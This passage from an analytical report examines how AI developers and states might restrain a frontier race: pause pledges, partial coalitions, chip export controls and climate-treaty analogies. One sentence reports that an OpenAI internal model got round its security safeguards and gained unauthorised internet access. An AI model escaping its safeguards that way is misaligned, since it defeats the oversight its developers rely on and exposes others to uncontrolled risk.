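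The judgement about overall risk closely resembles the central question in the race models, which is how much danger a second racer adds. Once a rival has released a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks, OpenAI could argue that releasing a similar one adds little danger. The more reckless the developer that stays out, the easier this condition is to meet. OpenAI also makes the assessment itself and has a commercial interest in the answer.

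Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar exception by October 2024. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Outside that exception, the policy committed Anthropic to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

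The February 2026 revision dropped that general promise. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on. The new rule, as quoted in a reader's comment on the short story *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, requires Anthropic to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it either has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer has a lead.

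The rule limits how long a company must pause to the length of its lead over competitors. If Anthropic were two months ahead and needed five months to fix a dangerous fault, it would delay for two months and could then resume with the fault only partly fixed. If it had no lead, the rule would require no delay. Two companies that were level and followed the same rule would both continue, even if each was willing to stop if the other did.

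One argument for the rule is that Anthropic may keep it, whereas a company under pressure might have abandoned a promise to pause indefinitely. Another is that if a competitor slows down, Anthropic's lead lasts longer, and so does the delay that the rule can require. But the argument for the revision omits a benefit found in the original race model, where a wider gap makes the leader more careful.

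Such clauses could in theory discourage companies from staying out, because a company that refuses to adopt safeguards knows that its rivals may loosen theirs. Chander and Tulkens's stable agreement relies on a similar threat. In practice, the threat is weak against a company that believes it can win a race, and carrying it out also increases the danger to everyone else.

### Pledges that rivals matched

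Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must slow how fast they improve their models. It proposed steps of increasing difficulty. First, Anthropic would give independent evaluators the same access to its systems that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democracies would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments, which Amodei expected to be much harder.

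Anthropic committed to adopting the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would adopt evaluators with similar access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed slower development within nine hours.

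OpenAI's promise matched the least demanding part of the plan, outside evaluation. Evaluators take up staff time and may find embarrassing faults, but a company can let evaluators in and still train its next model on schedule. Neither Altman's reply nor Musk's fully endorsed the plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Laboratories would then still be racing to develop those capabilities.

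Even so, the episode is some evidence that a leader's example can spread without a treaty. Amodei describes one way this happens. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that recruits may exaggerate to please their new employer. He also objects that Anthropic has to build frontier models to have this influence, which encourages others to race too.

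### Companies that paused

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026, after an internal model got round its security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei (2026) set out these measures, along with principles for legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

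These acts of restraint set developers back more than any others in the record, and no agreement required them. The size of the setback depends on the developer's lead. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead over Chinese developers, but about 70% of a two-month lead over another American developer. The true loss is probably smaller, because a company can improve its existing models while it waits.

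Anthropic's delay is a better example than OpenAI's pause of a company giving something up for a shared benefit. OpenAI had just lost control of a model, which exposes a company to lawsuits, regulators and worried customers, so stopping to repair its security may have been in its own interest whatever its rivals did. Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. But the delay also came when both companies wanted to persuade the public and the government that they were careful.

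Neither company treats this kind of restraint as a substitute for rules that cover everyone. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI called for common industry standards so that companies that take longer over safety do not lose out to faster ones. Two months earlier, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) had listed the obstacles, including competition at home and with China, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI had put off its sale for the year.

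The pauses came from leading companies, which could expect rivals, governments and the press to notice. A smaller developer such as Mistral or Moonshot could not count on that attention. None of these cases is a pause by such a company, which would best test whether a smaller signatory will keep a burdensome limit while a leader stays out.

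## Can a coalition reduce the danger without the leader?

In the coalition model, every unit of restraint reduces risk by the same amount. In practice, how much an agreement reduces risk without the leader depends on the type of risk.

### When one developer is enough

Suppose five developers each cause ten serious accidents a year, such as dangerous medical advice or a failure in a power grid. If four of them sign an agreement that prevents their accidents, the total falls from 50 to 10, an 80% reduction even though the fifth developer stays out.

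Now suppose the danger is a catastrophe that can happen only once, and each unrestrained developer independently has a chance p of causing it. With all five unrestrained, the risk is 1 − (1 − p)^5. If four hold back completely, the risk falls to p.

| Each developer's chance of causing the catastrophe | Risk with all five unrestrained | Risk if four hold back | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
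| 1% | 4.9% | 1% | 80% |
| 10% | 41% | 10% | 76% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% | 48% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 90% | 10% |

If each developer is unlikely to cause the catastrophe, the four signatories achieve almost as much as they do with ordinary accidents. But they give up their work to remove only a tenth of the risk if each developer is very likely to cause it. The more dangerous people think advanced AI is, the less reason they therefore have to want a partial agreement.

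The systems' chances of causing a catastrophe are probably not independent. Developers train their models in similar ways, so the same hidden flaw might make any of their systems uncontrollable. In the extreme case, either all five systems would cause a catastrophe or none would, so the four signatories would achieve nothing by holding back. If some developers took more precautions than others, the risk in that case would depend only on the least careful one. The signatories would also achieve nothing if only the most capable system were dangerous and its developer had stayed out.

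Misuse falls somewhere in between. If four developers turn a criminal away, he can try the fifth, so the signatories stop only the people who don't know about the alternative or can't get access to it. A casual fraudster might give up, but somebody determined to build a pathogen would look for the least guarded model.

In the example, the abstainer is also no bigger than the other developers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the AI computing power it tracks at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If accidents rise in proportion to computing power, an agreement covering everyone except those five companies would reach at most 29% of accidents. Members could reach more by regulating what the five companies sell in members' markets.

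### MIRI's plan for dealing with outsiders

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes the strongest case for a partial coalition. This American non-profit expects superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone, and its Technical Governance Team wants an international halt until developers can build superintelligence safely. The team accepts that one reckless project outside the agreement could make the members' restraint futile, so its plan also depends on controlling what outsiders can build.

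*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides a full draft agreement. The draft forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Anyone whose chips have more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025, must keep those chips in a monitored facility. At a realistic speed of 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

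Members then apply these limits to everyone else through the things outsiders need:

- They stop selling AI chips to outsiders, along with the machines for making them.
- They check how customers use the chips in their own data centres, so that an outsider cannot rent what it isn't allowed to buy.
- They forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world, because even a few experts who moved abroad could help an outsider a great deal.
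- Their intelligence services look for secret projects. If they find one, the coalition moves from sanctions to cyberattacks, and finally to seizing or disabling the hardware.

An outsider's existing chips would also fail or become obsolete over time. MIRI expects slower progress outside the coalition and a better chance of detecting dangerous training, but concedes that a pause without global coverage cannot eliminate the risk.

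It also concedes that outsiders burden members even if they never build anything dangerous, since members have to monitor them. The burden is heaviest at the start, when there are many outsiders to watch and few members to share the work. Small countries, which have less money and smaller intelligence services, are the most likely to hesitate to join.

### Who controls the chips

An outsider would struggle to replace its suppliers because few companies can do each step of the work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power and that one Taiwanese company makes most of the chips in AI data centres. The other entries in the table come from MIRI and Epoch AI.

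| Step | Main companies | Home | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, then Google and Amazon | United States | Nvidia has over 60% |
| Manufacturing them | TSMC | Taiwan | One company makes most |
| Machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) | ASML | Netherlands | Sole supplier |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Three companies dominate |
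| Owning the finished chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | United States | Five companies have 71% |

A leading chip requires every one of these steps, so a coalition could in principle block production by controlling one of them. A refusal would take effect faster at some steps than at others. A country that can no longer rent computing power loses it the same day, whereas one that can no longer buy ASML's machines can keep running its existing chip factories and will be held back mainly when it tries to build new ones.

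Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that even leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic depend on cloud companies for their computing power. The American government is the one with authority over those cloud companies, and it could use that authority to restrain both developers without any foreign help.

### Outsiders that need the coalition and outsiders that don't

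A coalition of the United States, China and their allies would have enormous leverage over a country with no chip industry, because that country could not make frontier chips, and could not buy or rent them in large numbers.

China would be harder to contain if it stayed out, because it is trying to reproduce every step of the AI chip supply chain and already has laboratories not far behind the frontier. Losing foreign supplies would still hurt it, since its companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

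If the United States stayed out, the coalition would lack the main chip designers, the largest cloud companies and most of the existing chips. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could still refuse to supply the United States. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, an American industry that received no new chips for a year would have about 30% of the computing power it would otherwise have had. That would be a severe setback, but the industry would still have nearly all the chips it started with, enough to keep training at today's scale.

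MIRI argues that the two leaders, the United States and China, could together contain everyone else. It does not claim that a coalition could work without both, and its argument gives little support to the idea that other countries could contain one of them. Its draft agreement makes the two countries the founding members of the governing council. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China had an agreement that nobody enforced elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

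MIRI's *The Coalition* bases its case that both would join on history, including the alliance of Britain and the United States with the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. Rivals do sometimes unite against a shared threat. But Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union when that alliance formed, whereas governments still disagree about whether superintelligence threatens them at all.

### Middle powers without either leader

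Other proposals focus on middle powers, in case neither leader joins. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that the term has no settled definition. In AI, it usually means countries such as Japan, South Korea, France or Canada, which have money and expertise but no company at the frontier.

The most ambitious plan comes from Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that want to prevent superintelligence. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. They would agree in advance which kinds of research trigger which penalties, and impose them together so that the target could not single out one member for retaliation. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output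 and 20% of its population.

The European Union and India would together just pass both tests. They would control ASML and could close a very large market, but they would have no factory that makes leading AI chips and only a small share of such chips already in use. The threshold measures economic weight, which matters for a trade embargo but is a poor guide to how far a coalition could slow an American or Chinese laboratory.

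In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls this plan an admirably honest account of what it would take. But he thinks it has no chance, because it requires middle powers to threaten to sabotage a former ally's digital infrastructure, and no American government would let another country dictate its AI policy.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) says that Europe, Japan and South Korea have considerable leverage because they supply chip-making machines, optics, measuring equipment, wafers and memory that American companies need. But it advises them not to use this leverage to apply pressure, since that would provoke a confrontation they should avoid. It recommends that they pool their computing capacity and buy from one another, so that no foreign government can cut them off from AI altogether. This could make them more independent, but it would not slow the leader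 and would add some computing capacity to the world.

Forethought, a research organisation, doubts that middle powers could catch up with the United States. It suggests that they instead hold on to factories, chip-making and, where they have them, nuclear weapons, as leverage for a guarantee that American superintelligence will refuse to crush them. In the race models, such a guarantee would raise the value of losing safely, which makes restraint easier to justify. It would protect middle powers if the leader meant them harm, but not if the leader could not control its own system.

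### Ways around a blockade

An outsider cut off from chips can try to make its own. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, still has a small share of the world's computing power, but Stanford HAI finds it is growing. China also has many of ASML's older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light and can make fairly advanced chips with more effort. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), Chinese companies have stockpiled these machines, so the remaining way to apply pressure is to stop servicing them.

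Stockpiles of finished chips are a bigger problem if the danger is close. Chips do wear out, as MIRI says, but they last for years, so a project that needs two more years can finish with the ones it has. A blockade is much more effective if it begins while the outsider still has few chips.

More efficient training would weaken every limit that depends on counting chips. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years, barely above the level at which monitoring starts. The sixteen chips that anyone may keep without inspection could then train it in about three weeks instead of five years.

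The draft tries to prevent this by restricting research on algorithms and letting officials tighten the thresholds quickly. But members can restrict only their own researchers, and they cannot remove knowledge that an outsider already has. MIRI expects a country with few chips to need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage through such research. An essay in Persuasion that also favours a ban warns that monitoring could become impossible within a few years. A leading developer outside the coalition would have both the chips and the researchers, so MIRI's estimate does not apply to it.

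### Retaliation

Middle powers would also have to withstand the leader's response. Brookings expects that even a cautious effort to gain independence could lead Washington to restrict advanced processors, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, impose trade measures on semiconductors or use its security relationships to discourage participation. An embargo against American AI would presumably provoke a harsher response.

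In June 2026 an American export order required Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A country whose hospitals or factories relied on them would have lost access at once. Japan's national project for industrial AI, Noetra, is exposed to similar pressure because it plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

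The countries that control the bottlenecks would also bear the cost of using them as leverage. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reports that ASML earns only about 1% of its revenue in Europe and that its EUV machines go almost entirely to the United States and East Asia. If the Netherlands stopped those sales, one Dutch company would bear most of the cost, while every country would share any gain in safety. Other members might have to compensate the Netherlands, and the United States could offer it a separate deal to leave.

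The Netherlands does not fully control its own bottleneck either. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would further restrict sales and servicing of ASML's machines in China. It would give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls before the United States applied its own rules to foreign products that contain American technology. In November 2026 the Dutch government called this unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The government was defending its sovereignty and ASML's business, and it gave no sign of wanting to limit AI.

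ASML has an interest in the race too. It owns about 11% of Mistral, and the two companies are building European computing capacity for training models. Both belong to a new alliance of European technology companies. When the alliance launched in December, President Macron said Europe could win the race and wanted to.

### The risk of conflict

If sanctions fail, MIRI's plan allows the coalition to attack the outsider's hardware. MIRI cites the treatment of North Korea and Iran as precedents. Foreign powers repeatedly sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, and North Korea faced crippling sanctions but still built nuclear weapons. If a single AI project could cause human extinction, the coalition's enforcement cannot fail even once.

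MIRI's *Summary* replies that states might attack dangerous AI projects with or without an agreement, and that a treaty gives them peaceful alternatives such as inspections and a way to settle disputes. This is a good argument for an agreement that includes the leader, but if the leader stays out, nobody can inspect its data centres, and the coalition has to rely on sanctions and force.

Threats of force are least credible against the countries that matter most. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a forecast by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that great powers would stop a rival's bid for superintelligence with cyberattacks or even strikes on its data centres. That forecast concerns states of comparable strength, whereas middle powers that threatened an American or Chinese data centre would face a much stronger, nuclear-armed military. *Superintelligence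 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even between equals, the United States and China, a race could provoke a conflict that turns nuclear.

A coalition that tries to stop the leader by force could therefore start a catastrophic war. Its members have to weigh the expected harm from war against any reduction in the risk from AI, and both are hard to estimate.

### The supply coalition that already exists

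Many of the countries in the chip supply chain already cooperate, but under American leadership. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to help trusted partners compete with China over AI supply chains (Atlantic Council, *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*, 2026). By summer 2026 it included the European Union, Taiwan and 24 countries, among them Japan and South Korea, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

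On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Anews reported that American officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign soon afterwards.

The text, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), commits the signatories to protect sensitive technologies and infrastructure from theft, hostile control and disruption. It includes plans for working groups on policies that favour innovation, AI adoption, supply chains and security. It mentions misuse as a risk to national security, but it does not limit training, require tests or provide for inspections. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said in a speech at the Hudson Institute that the purpose of Pax Silica was to secure the supply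 chains needed to win the AI race.

Pax Silica shows that countries with different strengths in the supply chain can agree to protect it together. They join because the leader invites them and they expect commercial and security benefits, so their membership is little evidence of whether they would join a coalition to restrain the leader.

The United States may even make a coalition without it harder to form. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, stating that members of Pax Silica cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter was probably aimed at a rival organisation that China had launched in July. It is unclear whether the department ever sent it, but the wording is broad enough to cover a safety agreement among middle powers.

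## Which terms draw parties in when the leader hesitates?

A coalition that cannot force a leading developer to stop can still try to make joining more attractive than staying out. Its members can postpone everyone's duties until enough parties have joined, penalise outsiders through trade, or offer money and technology. There is some evidence that each of these brings in smaller or weaker parties, but a leader with a large market of its own is much harder to bring in.

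### Duties that wait for enough members

Under a minimum participation clause, an agreement binds nobody until a stated number or share of parties has joined. This makes joining early safer. The Kyoto Protocol, for instance, did not bind the European Union and Japan until 2005, three years after they ratified it. Without such a clause, a country that slowed its AI laboratories first would lose ground to every country that was still deciding.

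A high threshold also prevents free riding, because the agreement fails if any member stays out. In the earlier example of a leader and four small parties, an agreement among all five failed partly because a small party could get 90 by staying out and only 65 by joining. If the agreement takes effect only when all five join, a party that refuses gets nothing, since nobody stops any units.

The clause also lowers the payment needed to bring in the leader, since the leader can no longer count on getting 40 from the small parties' own agreement. To bring all five together, the small parties would have to pay it more than 110, instead of more than 150.

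But this works only if the leader believes that the others will do nothing without it. In the example, the four small parties could still gain 5 each by dropping the clause and restraining themselves. A leader that expects this will wait. If they keep the clause and the leader still refuses, they each lose the gain of 5.

### Would people reject an agreement that lets someone free ride?

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, tested how people respond to a partial agreement. Players stayed in the same group of four for 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 points and could keep them or put them into a common pool. Each point in the pool returned 0.4 points to every player, so a player lost by contributing alone, but all four gained if everyone contributed.

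Before contributing, players said whether they were willing to join an organisation whose members had to contribute all their points. The willing players then learned how many of them there were and voted on whether to form it, which required a unanimous vote. If it formed, its members shared a cost of 2 points, while players outside it could keep their own points and still collect from the pool. Other groups played the same game with a return of 0.65 points.

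The earnings in the table follow from these rules if outsiders contribute nothing. Without any contributions, everyone earns 20.

| Return per point | Willing players | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | How often they went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 15 | 36 | 3% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 23.3 | 44 | 23% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 31.5 | none outside | 69% |
| 0.65 | 2 | 25 | 46 | 38% |
| 0.65 | 3 | 38.3 | 59 | 37% |
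| 0.65 | 4 | 51.5 | none outside | 91% |

Most of the organisations that formed included every player, 79 of 95 at the lower return and 90 of 132 at the higher one. If players cared only about their own points, the theory would, as in Barrett's model, favour the smallest worthwhile organisation, which has three members at the lower return and two at the higher one. When one player stayed out at the lower return, the other three could each have raised their earnings from 20 to 23.3 by going ahead without that player, but they declined 77% of the time.

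Most players may still have been willing to accept, since a single refusal was enough to block an agreement. If players voted independently, a 23% success rate among three players implies that each accepted about 61% of the time. For four players, the same calculation gives 91%. One resentful government could likewise block an AI agreement that needs unanimous consent to start.

Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to a dislike of unequal outcomes. Players may also have refused in order to put pressure on the one who stayed out, since they would meet again in the next round. Full membership became more common over time. At the lower return, it rose from 70% of the organisations formed in the first five rounds to 86% in the last five. The option of forming an organisation also raised average contributions compared with groups without it.

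Governments sometimes reason in a similar way. Kosfeld and colleagues note that in 2006 a Dutch government advisory council advised against following the Kyoto targets too closely, partly because large countries such as the United States had not ratified. But in the experiment, the player who stayed out had no more to lose by joining than anyone else. A leading AI developer would give up much more than the others, so the pressure that worked in the experiment might not work on it.

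Demanding terms can also discourage people from joining. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm's *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* reports another laboratory experiment, in which few players joined when members had to do whatever was best for the group as a whole. Kosfeld and colleagues required as much of their members but let them back out if too few others joined, which may help explain why so many were willing to join.

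### The price of Kyoto's threshold

When a country leaves an agreement, a participation clause can transfer its bargaining power to a country that remains, as the Kyoto Protocol's did to Russia. The protocol needed ratification by countries that had produced 55% of industrial countries' 1990 emissions. The United States had produced 36.1% and Russia 17.4%. Once the United States was out, any group with more than 8.9% could block the treaty, so Russia could do so alone.

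Russia could do so alone. Böhringer and Vogt point out in *The Dismantling of a Breakthrough* that Japan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could too if they acted together. These four countries produced about 12% of the emissions in the paper's data.

Russia used this position to nearly double its credit for managed forests, although Löschel and Zhang report that almost all the other parties had insisted that the earlier deal could not be reopened. The extra 15.4 million tonnes of carbon a year were probably worth little at first, because Russia already had more permits than it could profitably sell. The concessions to all the remaining members mattered more. Böhringer and Vogt calculate that credits for forests and farmland increased these members' combined surplus of permits from 32 to 166 million tonnes.

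A different threshold would have given this power to someone else. The table assumes that all the other industrial countries ratify.

| Share of 1990 emissions required | Who could have stopped the treaty |
|---|---|
| Above 82.6% | The United States or Russia, each alone |
| 63.9% to 82.6% | The United States alone |
| 46.5% to 63.9% (Kyoto used 55%) | Russia, once the United States had refused |
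| Below 46.5% | Neither, even if both refused |

With a lower threshold, the treaty could have started without either country, and Russia would have had less to bargain with. But then the members would have had to limit their emissions while two of the largest emitters did not.

An AI agreement could set its threshold as a share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own 71% of it. If each country were credited with the chips its companies own, any threshold above 29% would give the United States a veto. At 25%, the agreement could start without the United States, but only if China joined, because Chinese companies own just over 5%. China could then demand looser terms, as Russia did.

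Negotiators can reduce this leverage by having different duties start at different membership thresholds. Reporting and outside tests might apply once a few countries have joined, because they put members at little disadvantage even if a rival does neither. A limit on training could take effect only when the leader joins. This would protect early members from the largest competitive losses and prevent a single reluctant country from delaying the whole agreement.

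### Trade penalties that nobody had to use

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries that stayed out. Members have never used these sanctions, according to *The Strategic Value of Carbon Tariffs*, but researchers think the threat helped bring in nearly every country. It is hard to tell how much the threat mattered, because the sanctions could have gone unused either because it worked or because it was unnecessary. According to Barrett, industrial countries would have wanted to ban these chemicals anyway, so the threat never had to persuade a reluctant leader to join.

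Barrett reviewed other treaties meant to supply a global public good. According to Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015), Barrett found very few that made countries do much more than they would have done alone, and all of those used external penalties. An external penalty takes away something unrelated to the problem, such as access to a market. If members instead punish a polluter by polluting more, they also suffer the damage.

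Nordhaus proposes a climate club whose members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and penalize non-members by putting the same small tariff on everything imported from them. He tests the idea in a model with 15 countries and regions, using four carbon prices and tariffs from 0% to 10%.

Without a tariff, no region joins at any of the four carbon prices. At $25 a tonne, nine of the 15 regions join with a 1% tariff, and a 3% tariff achieves all the possible gains from cooperation. At $50 a tonne, a 5% tariff achieves nearly all of them. At $100, some regions stay out even with a 10% tariff, because they would rather pay it than cut emissions that much. With medium tariffs, a $100 target produces a lower average carbon price worldwide than a $50 target.

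The model includes a case close to that of a reluctant leader, in which the other rich countries have joined a club with a carbon price of $25 and the United States has to decide whether to join. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | US joins, no tariff | US stays out, no tariff | US joins, 4% tariff | US stays out, 4% tariff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 | −11.9 | −0.3 |
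| Climate damage avoided | +10.7 | +7.3 | +10.7 | +7.3 |
| Effect of tariffs | 0 | 0 | +36.7 | −15.6 |
| Total | −1.2 | +7.0 | +35.5 | −8.6 |

With the tariff, the United States gains $44.1 billion by joining, instead of losing $8.2 billion. Most of the change comes from the $36.7 billion it gains by taxing imports from countries still outside. That income would disappear if everyone joined, but even without it the United States would do better to join, since it would lose $1.2 billion inside the club and $8.6 billion outside.

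Across all the combinations with a tariff, the United States joins in 70% of cases, the European Union in 83%, China in 63% and India in 53%. These results depend on the generous assumption that countries outside the club do not retaliate. Nordhaus would change international trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation, but the countries facing the tariffs would have little reason to agree.

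### When the leader hits back

*Paris after Trump* (2017), by Böhringer and Rutherford, studies what happens if the United States can respond to a carbon tariff, which taxes imports according to the emissions from making them. Nordhaus had already found that such tariffs give countries little incentive to join, because most emissions come from things that countries don't export. The United States exports less than 1% of its electricity.

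In Böhringer and Rutherford's model, the United States, China and Europe can each choose their tariffs. A carbon tariff alone might cost the United States more than keeping its Paris pledge. But if the United States can respond by setting the tariffs on all imports that benefit it most, it is clearly better off leaving the agreement, not counting any political value it sees in cooperation.

If China and Europe then respond in kind, the tariff war could cost the United States more than compliance would have. But China would also lose so much that it should prefer to let the United States go. China sells 2.1% of its output to the United States, which sells only 0.5% of its own to China. The United States can therefore expect China not to carry out the threat.

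Winchester (2018), in *Can tariffs be used to enforce Paris climate commitments?*, is more pessimistic about carbon tariffs. He finds that, even without a trade war, the United States would lose less by paying them than by meeting its Paris targets. In the 2017 version, he also found that carefully chosen tariffs on a wider range of goods could make refusal more expensive than compliance, though the countries imposing them would also suffer large losses.

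These studies disagree with Nordhaus less than they first appear to, because a tariff on everything a country exports can be large enough to change its decision, while a tariff on carbon alone usually can't. Whether other countries will impose the larger penalty depends on the risk of retaliation, so they are more likely to impose it on a medium-sized economy that depends on exports than on the United States.

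### Barring uncertified AI

Among the AI proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, one by Robert Trager and others most resembles a climate club. An International AI Organisation would certify states that comply with international safety standards. To be certified, a state would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. A state that stayed out would lose customers in every certified state, and its loss would grow as more states joined.

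Banning the leader's AI products could hurt members more than imposing a tariff would. A small tariff can leave the importing country slightly better off, because foreign sellers lower their prices and the treasury collects revenue. A ban on the leader's models raises no revenue and leaves members' hospitals, software companies and laboratories with weaker tools. If the ban also covered chips, members would struggle to build replacement models, so they would probably exempt chips and give up part of the penalty.

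The leader could also retaliate by withholding products that the members still wanted. Anthropic's suspension of two models in June 2026, after an American export order, showed how quickly access can be withdrawn. If a coalition's members depend on American models, carrying out its threat could leave it worse off than letting the leader stay out. China was in a similar position in the tariff war.

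Members could avoid some of these losses by certifying developers instead of states. An American company could then sell in Europe once it had passed the members' tests, even if its government stayed out. The EU's AI Act already works somewhat like this, since it applies to anyone who sells in the EU. Members would get safer products without losing access to the best ones, but the leader's government would have less reason to join.

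If the organisation certified states, careful companies would lose foreign customers when their government refused to join. That would give them a reason to lobby for membership, although they might lobby for retaliation instead. A trade ban would not affect a model that a company or an army used only internally.

### Benefit sharing and joint laboratories

Several of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review offer rewards for joining. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos suggest market access and a share of the benefits from AI. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others make sharing those benefits one of the main aims of a framework convention, a broad treaty to which members add detailed rules later.

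Other proposals would set up a joint laboratory. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would allow only an international laboratory to train models above 10^23 FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The laboratory would also study how to make AI systems do what people intend. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose a similar body with the exclusive right to train models above 10^24 FLOP.

A country without a frontier company could gain a great deal from a joint laboratory, because it would get access to models it could never build. The exchange looks much worse for the leader, which would have to close or hand over its most advanced projects and share the results with countries that contributed less. A joint laboratory is therefore more likely to attract countries that are behind than the leader, whose membership matters most.

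Nordhaus's other objection to sharing out the gains is that no division is stable if a majority can always change it. Suppose three countries gain 300 by cooperating and agree to take 100 each. Two of them can make a new deal that gives them 110 each and the third only 80. The third can then offer one of those two a better deal, and so on.

McGinty, by contrast, found that payments make agreements among unequal countries more stable. He asked only whether a single member would leave, while in Nordhaus's example a majority can rewrite the bargain. An AI treaty could prevent such a rewrite by fixing the shares in advance and requiring every member's consent to change them.

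### Sharing discoveries to end a race

In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager model a deal in which the leader shares some of its technical discoveries in exchange for the laggard giving up a dangerous line of research. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology under a treaty in which they promise not to seek nuclear weapons.

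In the model, two countries build up knowledge, and neither knows when the next discovery will come. Each discovery brings some benefit, but deploying it may also harm both countries. The first to reach transformative AI gains a large advantage, and the other suffers a loss.

Sharing discoveries would be a better way than money to keep the laggard out of this race. It keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise, so the leader has a reason to keep sharing. If the leader pays in instalments instead, it can stop once the laggard has no chance of catching up, so the laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

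Whether the leader and the laggard can make a deal depends on the gap between them. If early AI advances bring only small benefits, the leader can persuade the laggard not to compete, provided the laggard is far enough behind. If these benefits and the prize for finishing first are both large, the laggard must be close enough to be a threat, or the leader has no reason to share. In some cases the gap must be neither too large nor too small. Stafford and Trager find that such deals can survive even if neither country can fully check what the other is doing.

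About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Some consider civilian assistance an important reason why countries such as Egypt and Ukraine did without them. Alliances also contributed, since a country under a great power's protection has less need of its own bomb. Critics argue that civilian help has sometimes spread weapons technology. This problem would be worse with AI, because a discovery that improves an ordinary model often improves a dangerous one too.

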